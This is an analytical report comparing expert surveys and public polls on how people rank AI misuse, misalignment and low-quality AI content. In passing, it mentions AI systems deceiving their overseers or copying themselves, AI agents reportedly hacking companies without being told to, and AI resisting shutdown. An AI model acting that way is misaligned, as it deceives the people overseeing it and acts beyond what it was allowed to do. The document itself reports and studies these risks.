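Other writers worry that attention to AI's present failures leads people to underrate what it can do. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which Jacobin published the day after Seymour's article, Leigh Phillips criticises people on the left who dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. He argues that the dangers are real and that unions and governments should confront them together.

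Sumner (2026), in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, describes a mood in which laughing at the AI threat has become the only respectable position. He does not trust the heads of AI companies and has a low opinion of their products, but he argues that a system can be both stupid and deadly. Marcetic's story of the Chinese ship supports this claim.

This complaint involves a different mechanism from limited attention. Someone who sees a chatbot recommend glue on pizza may conclude that AI is too weak to be dangerous. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can fail at simple tasks and still be very good at breaking into computers. It is unknown whether many people reason this way. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, but headlines about bias or misinformation don't make AI look incompetent. A proper test would involve showing people AI's blunders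 and then asking how capable they think it is.

### Which versions hold up

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments refute the simplest version of the argument, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. A weaker version, in which months of coverage gradually reduce other concerns, remains possible, though the pandemic research counts against it. The best-supported part of the argument is that news and social media have limited attention, but the evidence for this comes from climate change and COVID-19 and doesn't show whether different AI risks compete for that attention or share it.

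The claims about money, researchers and companies' gains are mostly untested. The legal examples rule out complete neglect of present harms but not partial neglect. There is no direct evidence for or against the reverse complaint.

Evidence that attention to one risk takes attention from another would not establish which risk matters more. Moving researchers from low-quality AI content to misalignment would be sensible if misalignment is the greater danger, and a distraction if it is not. Critics who call such a move a distraction are therefore assuming a ranking, for which they need separate evidence.

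## How experts rank the three risks

In three large surveys of experts since 2023, some form of misuse ranked above misalignment. The lead can be measured directly in two of them. It is a few percentage points in one and nearly a factor of three in the other. Much of that difference comes from what the researchers asked and whom. Only one of the surveys counted low-quality AI content separately.

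### How the MIT Delphi study worked

The most detailed comparison comes from a Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. In September 2025, 272 experts gave ratings and, if they wished, reasons. In October and November, the researchers sent them charts of the panel's ratings and the anonymous comments, then asked again. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

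Every participant needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Participants rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 participants, 125 said they knew about misalignment, 84 about weapons and cyberattacks, and 71 about false information. Comparing the ratings of two risks therefore partly means comparing the groups of people who rated them.

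For each risk, the researchers asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years, and each expert divided 100 points among five levels. MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) behind the study, publishes the full scale. It covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content |
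|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Harmful falsehoods that affect thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalisation |
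| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Civil war, or a global breakdown of truth and trust |

The scale has no level that covers a loss of 50 billion dollars. The researchers first set the threshold for catastrophe at 10 billion dollars, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

The experts had to rate each risk by the worst kind of harm it could cause, so a risk that killed nobody could still count as catastrophic. The scale also doesn't clearly require the harm to come from a single disaster. One expert who rated discrimination by AI added up losses across the economy year by year, and by that method 20 billion dollars a year for five years would count as a catastrophe. Another expert might have imagined a sudden collapse. The percentages are easier to interpret as a measure of serious concern than as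 the probability of one well-defined event.

### What the panel estimated

The experts considered two futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately did not specify those efforts, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

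| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Mean severity, business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 3.49 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 3.49 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | below 3.44 |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% | 3.44 |

Weapons and cyberattacks lead misalignment by about four percentage points, but a different set of experts could easily have produced a different order. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and from 8.9 to 18.1 per cent for false information, and both ranges include misalignment's 17 per cent.

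False information ranked above misalignment on mean severity, although misalignment had the higher chance of catastrophe. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, each score is a probability-weighted average of five severity levels, so likely but moderate harm can outweigh a larger chance of catastrophe. The differences are also tiny, with the five highest risks within 0.05 of one another, which is the effect of moving five of an expert's 100 points up one level.

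The category with the highest chance of catastrophe, "dangerous capabilities", overlaps with both misuse and misalignment. It covers systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a criminal, the system's own goals or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fit in this category or under weapons. A system that deceives its overseers in pursuit of the wrong goal could likewise fit here or under misalignment. Neither risk's own percentage therefore includes all the harm that experts might expect from it.

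"Competitive dynamics", the race between AI developers or between states, also had a mean severity of 3.49. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). A race causes harm by leading people to release unsafe systems, so it is more a cause of misalignment and misuse than a separate risk to rank against them.

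These overlaps also affect the study's most widely quoted result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the figures this way, since one disaster could count under several headings.

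With mitigations, the experts' estimate for misalignment fell by nearly half, and their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by almost as much. The experts may think both risks are tractable, but the drops could also be large because the initial estimates were higher or because some experts knew of measures already under way. The study can't separate these explanations, so it gives little guidance on where an extra million dollars would do the most good.

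### Where slop fits in the study

The 24 categories do not include slop. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines three that come close:

- False or misleading information: AI systems inadvertently produce or spread falsehoods.
- Loss of consensus reality: highly personalised misinformation leaves people in separate "filter bubbles" and weakens their shared sense of what is true.
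- Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort: AI reproduces creative work, which disrupts creative industries and may make people value human skill less.

The first category includes wrong answers that a chatbot gives to a single user and nobody publishes. The second covers false content aimed at particular people, whereas most slop is aimed at anyone who will click. The third would apply even if the AI's work were excellent. Deliberate disinformation has its own category under misuse. The 12.8 per cent for false information is therefore not an estimate of how likely slop is to cause a catastrophe.

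### The experts' top three concerns

The researchers also asked all 272 experts which of the 24 risks most concerned them over the next five years. Each expert could choose up to three, this time including risks outside their own field.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
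| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had each chosen three risks at random, 12.5 per cent of them would have chosen each risk. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, but nearly three quarters of the experts did not. About 14 more experts chose the top-ranked risk than chose loss of consensus reality.

The five most popular choices include two kinds of harm to public information but not misalignment. Overreliance on AI moves even more, from 20th by severity to eighth among top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may choose risks prominent outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale misses. The list of options probably matters too. With only three choices, someone worried about powerful AI escaping control could choose either misalignment or dangerous capabilities, and splitting that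 worry makes each option look less popular.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

The experts are not a random sample. The researchers invited 826 people, whom they found in their own database or through other participants' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel, about 40 per cent, came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and those who rate a particular risk have often chosen to work on it. They may also know more about it, so their higher estimates aren't necessarily wrong.

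Forecasting tournaments give far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, while their own panel gave 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the gap comes from the definition of a catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths in one of the tournaments but only one million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses for the panel. The kind of forecaster probably matters too, because earlier research found that subject experts often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

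Saeri and colleagues say that their results broadly agree with those from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This is a loose standard for a ranking, because weapons and cyberattacks score less than twice as high as false information, and much smaller errors could reverse the order.

Vasco Grilo raised a more basic objection in the discussion of Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered the same harms from all sources, not only AI. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might have become associated with every risk without increasing it. The study did not estimate how likely the same harms would be without AI, so its misuse estimates don't show how much AI increases the risk. Misalignment is less affected, because it can't happen without an AI system.

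After three rounds of discussion, experts still disagreed about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found that they disagreed more about misalignment and some other risks with no historical record than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. Some who commented on misalignment expected models capable of long, sophisticated attacks by 2030. Others replied that current AI has no goals of its own and only reflects the human values in its training.

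The survey's wording may partly explain the second reply. It described the risk as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but a harmful tendency that training instilled by accident is also misalignment, even if it wouldn't be called the system's own goal. Experts who took the phrase literally may have rated a narrower risk than those who did not.

### What 4,260 AI researchers said

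*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group. The University College London (UCL) team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a public repository. Of these, 7.6 per cent started the survey, and the final dataset has 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. The results were published in March 2026, but respondents answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024.

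Most of these people built, studied or applied AI and did not specialise in its dangers. More than three quarters worked in universities or research organisations. Eighty-seven per cent said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent said that the risks are greater.

The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The 3,718 people who wrote something gave a wide range of answers:

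| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Slop | 1.1% |

Malicious use was the most common worry, with roughly 390 answers, while about 40 mentioned slop. No worry reached 11 per cent, so most researchers were most worried about something other than malicious use.

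The order changed when the same people chose harms from a ready-made list. Disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime came top. Forms of misuse again ranked high, but the use of data without consent was much less prominent when people had to think of a worry themselves.

### Why "only 3 per cent" depends on the coding

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk, and present this as evidence that the risk gets too much attention. The figure is accurate for that one category, but it understates how many people were worried about losing control of AI.

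The team sorted the written answers into 51 categories, or codes. One researcher drafted a list from a tenth of the answers, and the team then revised it. Each answer could receive up to three codes, so the published shares add up to about 137 per cent. The answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" counted under existential risk, while a fear of high-stakes decisions by AI that might not be aligned with human interests counted under alignment and control. Other codes covered advanced AI, vague fears about safety, and human disempowerment.

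Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. She also acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

Grouping related codes shows how much the choice matters. The wide counts below are upper limits, because any answer that received two codes from the same group would be counted twice.

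| Risk | Narrow count | Wide count | Codes added in the wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10.6% (malicious use) | 32.1% | Inappropriate use, misinformation, manipulation, fraud |
| Misalignment | 4.0% (alignment and control) | 12.0% | Existential risk, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment |
| Slop | 1.1% (slop) | 3.1% | Creativity, difficulty telling AI from human content, data contamination |

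Misuse ranks well ahead of misalignment when both are counted the same way, and low-quality AI content ranks last. Misalignment could come first only if an analyst compared its wide count with the narrow count for misuse. The headline figure of 3 per cent is therefore misleading about the size of the concern but not about the ranking.

The misuse codes are unclear too. The team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example was an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like deliberate harm. The misinformation example described fake videos that influence how people vote, which is disinformation if someone makes them for that purpose. Karanam says that few people who mentioned misuse gave details, so it was often unclear whether they meant criminals or careless users. Some of the 32.1 per cent therefore belongs in other categories.

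Even the slop category is mixed, since its example describes a "deluge" of disinformation, misinformation and poor content that displaces good human work. The low count may also reflect the date, because the word "slop" was not yet widely known in mid-2024. But few people described the problem in other words.

### Earlier and related surveys

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. Their survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now mainly of historical interest. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86 per cent for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, 79 per cent for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73 per cent for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with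 badly set goals did not make the top five.

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 per cent or more.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise this survey for treating AI researchers as if they could predict the future better than others, and point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. They are right that being good at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting. But an open question about one worry does not show how seriously people take the worries they did not mention.

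In *Expert Survey* (2025), another panel rated research approaches to making AI more reliable and secure, rather than the risks themselves. Each approach's score was its importance multiplied by its tractability, up to a maximum of 25. The experts ranked capability forecasting first, and six of their ten most promising approaches involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests help against both misuse and misalignment.

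### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | Question | Misuse | Misalignment | Slop or the nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 21.0% (weapons and cyberattacks) | about 17% | 12.8% (false information) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Up to three top concerns | 26.8% (weapons and cyberattacks) | Outside the top five | 21.6% (loss of consensus reality) |
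| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | One greatest worry | 10.6% (malicious use) | 4.0% (alignment and control) | 1.1% (slop) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Scenarios that deserve substantial or extreme concern | 73% (dangerous groups) | Outside the top five | 86% (false information) |

The format of the question probably explains most of the differences in size. If 100 researchers all rated their concern about misuse at 9 out of 10, misalignment at 8 and slop at 3, a survey of their ratings would put misalignment close behind misuse. A survey of their single greatest worry would show 100 per cent for misuse and zero for misalignment. This is how 3.4 per cent can name existential risk as their main worry in one survey while more than a third give it at least a 10 per cent chance in another.

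The format affects answers about slop in a similar way. Many people will agree, if asked directly, that a flood of false content deserves concern, but few think of low-quality content first. False information also includes deliberate deception, so the 86 per cent figure for it in Grace and colleagues' survey is weak evidence of concern about slop.

The rankings also depend on which experts are asked. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues contacted AI researchers in general. Within their sample, for example, women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8 against 4 per cent), and company researchers worried more about hype than others did (7 against 4 per cent). A survey with more women or more company staff would have produced somewhat different totals.

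It isn't obvious which group to trust more. Risk specialists have thought longest about how a catastrophe might happen, but they may have chosen the subject because they were already worried. People who build AI know its present limits but may have spent little time considering what more capable systems could do. O'Donovan and colleagues argue from the sociology of technology that those closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. Their survey is consistent with that idea, but testing it would require a matched group of outsiders.

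All three surveys also predate the events of 2026. The Delphi panel gave its last answers in November 2025, before Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations in a security test and before the Binance theft. The security test might have raised estimates for misalignment and the theft might have raised those for misuse, so it is hard to guess how the order would change. The UCL answers were published in 2026 but date from mid-2024, more than a year before the Delphi panel's, so they are useful evidence of what researchers thought then but not a current ranking.

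Belief about whether AGI is coming particularly affects answers about misalignment. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. About 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. The second group was far more likely to worry about hype (10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of the first group). The team did not define AGI, so some of this disagreement may be about what the term means.

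Survey respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and the great majority of them named a worry other than existential risk. Even if every respondent had shared their view of AGI, existential risk would probably still have ranked below malicious use.

Timing matters more when a survey asks about risk by a fixed date. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 could, without contradiction, give misalignment a low chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a high chance of causing one this century. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. That is more than eight times the highest estimate they cite from the tournament for an AI catastrophe by 2030, even though extinction is the worse outcome.

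## How the public ranks the three risks

When Americans have to choose between misuse and misalignment, more pick misuse, as the experts did. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), pollsters asked adults across the country which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 per cent gave no opinion. Yet in the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

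The two results are compatible, because someone who fears both dangers could pick only one in the first question. Since 73 per cent of adults were concerned about human survival and only 33 per cent named autonomous agents as the greater worry, at least 40 per cent were concerned about survival but did not name autonomous agents.

The survival question also doesn't specify who would be to blame, so someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI can truthfully answer that future AI might threaten human survival. A person can also be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely.

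Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The forced choice shows that more people worry most about misuse, but it doesn't measure how much more they worry. Suppose 52 people rate their concern about misuse at 8 out of 10 and about AI agents at 7, while 33 people rate misuse at 2 and agents at 9. More people would choose misuse, by 52 to 33, but average concern would be higher for agents, at 7.8 against 5.7.

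### Four ways to ask about extinction

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is the highest of several recent figures for the fear that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance of this. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which only a third saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The lowest figure is for Australia, from Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025).

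| Source | Date of poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| Landymore, on Politico's poll | September 2026 | Over 2,000 US adults | About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| ABC News | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction |
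| Roy Morgan | 2–4 October 2025 | 3,543 Australian adults | 25% believed AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread among the American figures. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could be very concerned and even call the chance moderate, without calling the risk high. The Australian figure is harder to explain, since "a risk" seems easy to agree to. The 20-year limit may have lowered the figure, and Roy Morgan asked the question a year earlier, before the incidents of 2026.

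The word "terrified" in Landymore's headline is stronger than the answers he reports. Seventeen per cent were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. Forty-eight per cent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Only 26 per cent thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, so Merchant's charge of "doom marketing" seems a minority view.

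The American polls in the table appeared after Jacob Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the headlines, but they can't show how much he changed people's minds. In response to another Quinnipiac question in September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This may hint that his effect was small, but fear of extinction could have risen without changing people's answers about daily life.

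### Hacking, human control and party

In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, the same people judged each risk on the same scale, so the risks can be compared. Pollsters interviewed 2,545 adults, and the margin of error was 2 points, according to 960 WELI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026).

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
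| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking came first even though the interviews ended before the Binance theft. But this doesn't clearly show that the public ranks misuse first, because "AI hacking secure computer systems" doesn't specify whether a person ordered the hacking. By October, the news had covered both criminals who used AI and OpenAI agents that had hacked companies without being told to. The comparison with extinction is also uneven, since hacking happens every day and extinction is the worst outcome anyone fears. A fairer test would compare concern about people who use AI to hack with concern about AI agents that hack without authorisation.

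None of the five risks is about low-quality content or false information, and hacking is the only one close to weaponisation.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about government priorities rather than fears. They interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and the poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation as that important, and slightly fewer rated competing with China that way.

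This is probably the best evidence that the public takes loss of control seriously, but it has two weaknesses. Respondents could call every goal very important, so they didn't have to choose between human control and anything else. They may also have understood "human control" differently. One person may have been thinking of a system that resists shutdown, and another of a bank that lets software decide who gets a loan.

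CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more had a different worry about the models. Its respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC sample, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

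Democrats and Republicans differ more over the risk of extinction than over the importance of keeping AI under human control. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). But similar shares of both parties thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

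### Where jobs come first

Many people worry more about job losses than about any of the three risks. The clearest examples are from Australia. Minderoo (2026), a philanthropic organisation, surveyed 2,010 Australians in January and listed their top concerns as job losses, privacy breaches and criminal misuse. In a 2023 Roy Morgan poll, people who thought AI created more problems than it solved gave job losses as their most common reason, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse (B&T's *57% Of Aussies Think AI Creates More Problems Than It Solves*).

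A leading concern may be one that only a minority of respondents mention. When Roy Morgan repeated its poll in 2025, only 14 per cent of respondents cited job losses and economic displacement as a reason for their view, according to HCAMag's *'National tension'*. Open questions draw many different answers, so each gets a small share, as happened in the UCL survey of AI researchers.

In the United States, job losses rank well above extinction as a worry, but below some forms of misuse. They came eight points behind hacking in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 77 per cent were worried about political chaos caused by America's rivals, and 71 per cent about AI putting too many people out of work permanently (GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*). The worry about rivals is a worry about misuse, probably disinformation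 in particular.

Privacy can also rank ahead of jobs as a concern. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63 per cent of American voters said AI mostly hurts privacy and 13 per cent said it helps (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). The gap was narrower for job creation, at 56 to 21 per cent. A privacy breach counts as misuse if someone steals the data to do harm, but not if a company collects more data than its users would like.

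Far more people expect AI to cause job losses than name them as their main worry. Nearly eight in ten Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and only 6 per cent think it will add jobs, according to Semafor's report on a survey by Gallup and Bentley University. In May, 78 per cent of respondents told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies wanted more power for themselves. Fewer thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine (71 per cent) or make tasks easier (68 per cent).

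There is less evidence from other countries on how people rank the three risks than on how they feel about AI in general. Lyons-Jones, who runs the Lowy Institute's annual poll, reports that 64 per cent of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of British and American surveys, finds that both publics may be more concerned than optimistic, though the evidence is mixed, and cautions against generalising to the rest of the world. People in a country where most welcome AI might well rank the three risks differently.

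### What people say about AI content

No pollster appears to have asked people to rank misalignment, misuse and low-quality AI content in a single question. The closest is Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August of that year. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe, and in their own words they gave three main reasons: it produces inaccurate information, bad actors can misuse it, and there is too little control and regulation.

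Those reasons don't match the three risks exactly. Inaccurate information includes chatbot errors that nobody publishes, and too little control could mean either that developers might lose control of the AI or that the government doesn't regulate the developers.

Polls about AI content have the same difficulty. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,036 adults in July and August and has a margin of error of 4.1 points. Twenty per cent said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. Nine per cent were extremely or very confident that information from AI, chatbots or search results was reliable and factual, while 49 per cent had little or no confidence in it. Thirty-five per cent thought AI would make it harder to correct false information.

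The distrust in these answers could limit the damage if it makes people check what they read. It does more harm if people also stop believing accurate information. However, 46 per cent of respondents expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand.

Advertising is closer to slop because people see it without asking to. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 79 per cent said that in the past 30 days they had seen advertisements that looked AI-made. Forty-nine per cent viewed this use of AI negatively and 19 per cent positively. The negative share was 66 per cent among people aged 18 to 29 and 38 per cent among those aged 45 to 59.

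People seem to object to AI content mainly for reasons other than poor quality. When a business discloses its use of AI, 53 per cent of Americans find it acceptable for AI to create the final text, images or videos, but 62 per cent object to AI-made people or voices. Most would therefore dislike an advertisement with an artificial actor even if it had been carefully checked and so wasn't slop under Willison's definition.

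Two surveys measured opinion of low-quality content more directly. Davison (2026) reports in *Consumers say GenAI has made content quality worse* that the research firm Gartner surveyed 307 American consumers in March 2026. Of these, 49 per cent agreed that generative AI had made the content available to them worse, as did 57 per cent of the younger consumers. Even a random sample of 307 people would have a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the survey can't show whether a majority of consumers agrees.

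The other survey comes from Incogni, a company that removes personal data from the internet. Its respondents named AI slop and data leaks as the main causes of their frustration online, according to TechRadar's *The internet is becoming more stressful and unlikeable*. Incogni profits from concern about data leaks, and TechSpot's *AI slop, privacy fears, and endless scrolling* (2026) calls the survey's focus on data unsurprising for that reason. Incogni has less obvious reason to exaggerate frustration with slop. But people can find slop the most annoying thing on the internet and still think it much less dangerous than a cyberattack, so neither survey shows where the public would rank it among the three risks.

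### Where the public and AI experts differ

Pew Research Center put the same questions to both groups in 2024. Its sample had more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 experts, according to an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, compare the shares who were extremely or very concerned:

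| Concern | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public differ most on jobs, by 31 points, but both rank jobs below inaccurate information. Both groups also worry about misuse. About two-thirds of the experts were highly worried about people using AI to impersonate others, and the public was even more worried. Pew did not compare the groups' concern about AI escaping human control, so we can't tell from the survey whether they agree about misalignment.

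The experts were much more optimistic about AI in general. Forty-seven per cent of them were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of the public, and 76 per cent of experts but only 24 per cent of the public expected AI to benefit them personally. People who expect to gain from AI may find it easier to dismiss the danger to other people's jobs. Or the experts may have known how much AI still could not do in 2024. Two years of rapid progress since then could have changed their answers on jobs more than their other answers in the table.

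Although the experts were optimistic about AI, 55 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly, nearly as many as the 59 per cent of the public. Among experts at universities, 60 per cent lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39 per cent of those at private firms.

### Why people rank the risks this way

Most research on why people fear some hazards more than others predates modern AI. From the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power on several qualities. Slovic explained in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. They are also wary of hazards that seem unknown, meaning new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard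 aroused, the more strictly people wanted government to regulate it, whereas experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths more closely.

By these standards, people should dread a permanent loss of control a great deal and slop very little. People often want protection from a terrible outcome even if they consider it unlikely, so this dread would explain why about eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control although only a third see a high risk of extinction.

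But this explanation is inferred from other hazards, and none of these polls measured dread. It also doesn't fit the result of Quinnipiac's forced choice well. If dread decided the answer, more respondents should have chosen autonomous AI agents over human wrongdoers, who are more familiar. Perhaps many respondents thought of people using AI to make weapons, which also inspires dread.

Older research also suggests that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. In a 1978 study, Americans thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. People can easily think of a crime that a person committed, but few can describe a harm that an AI system caused on its own initiative. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was most concerned about job losses, including his own, and pictured self-driving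 trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. His example of machines out of control was the film *The Terminator*.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that people are more aware of the AI failures they can see. In the study, 960 Americans each considered a scenario involving a fictional chatbot. The scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure and drew on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as developers' questionable collection and use of data.

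Misalignment also begins during training, where the public can't see it, so people may underestimate it until a model does something visibly wrong. Li and colleagues did not test this, and they recruited participants from a website for paid research volunteers rather than by random sampling. They also cite a study by Tolsdorf and colleagues in which people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. If that holds more widely, people see the faults closest to low-quality AI content as the most likely, but not necessarily the most serious.

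Familiarity makes many other hazards seem less frightening, but whether it does so for AI is unclear. In March 2026, 47 per cent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, according to YouGov (2026). Among those who had seen AI used but had never used it, the figure was 62 per cent. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Even among daily users, 48 per cent were worried about AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

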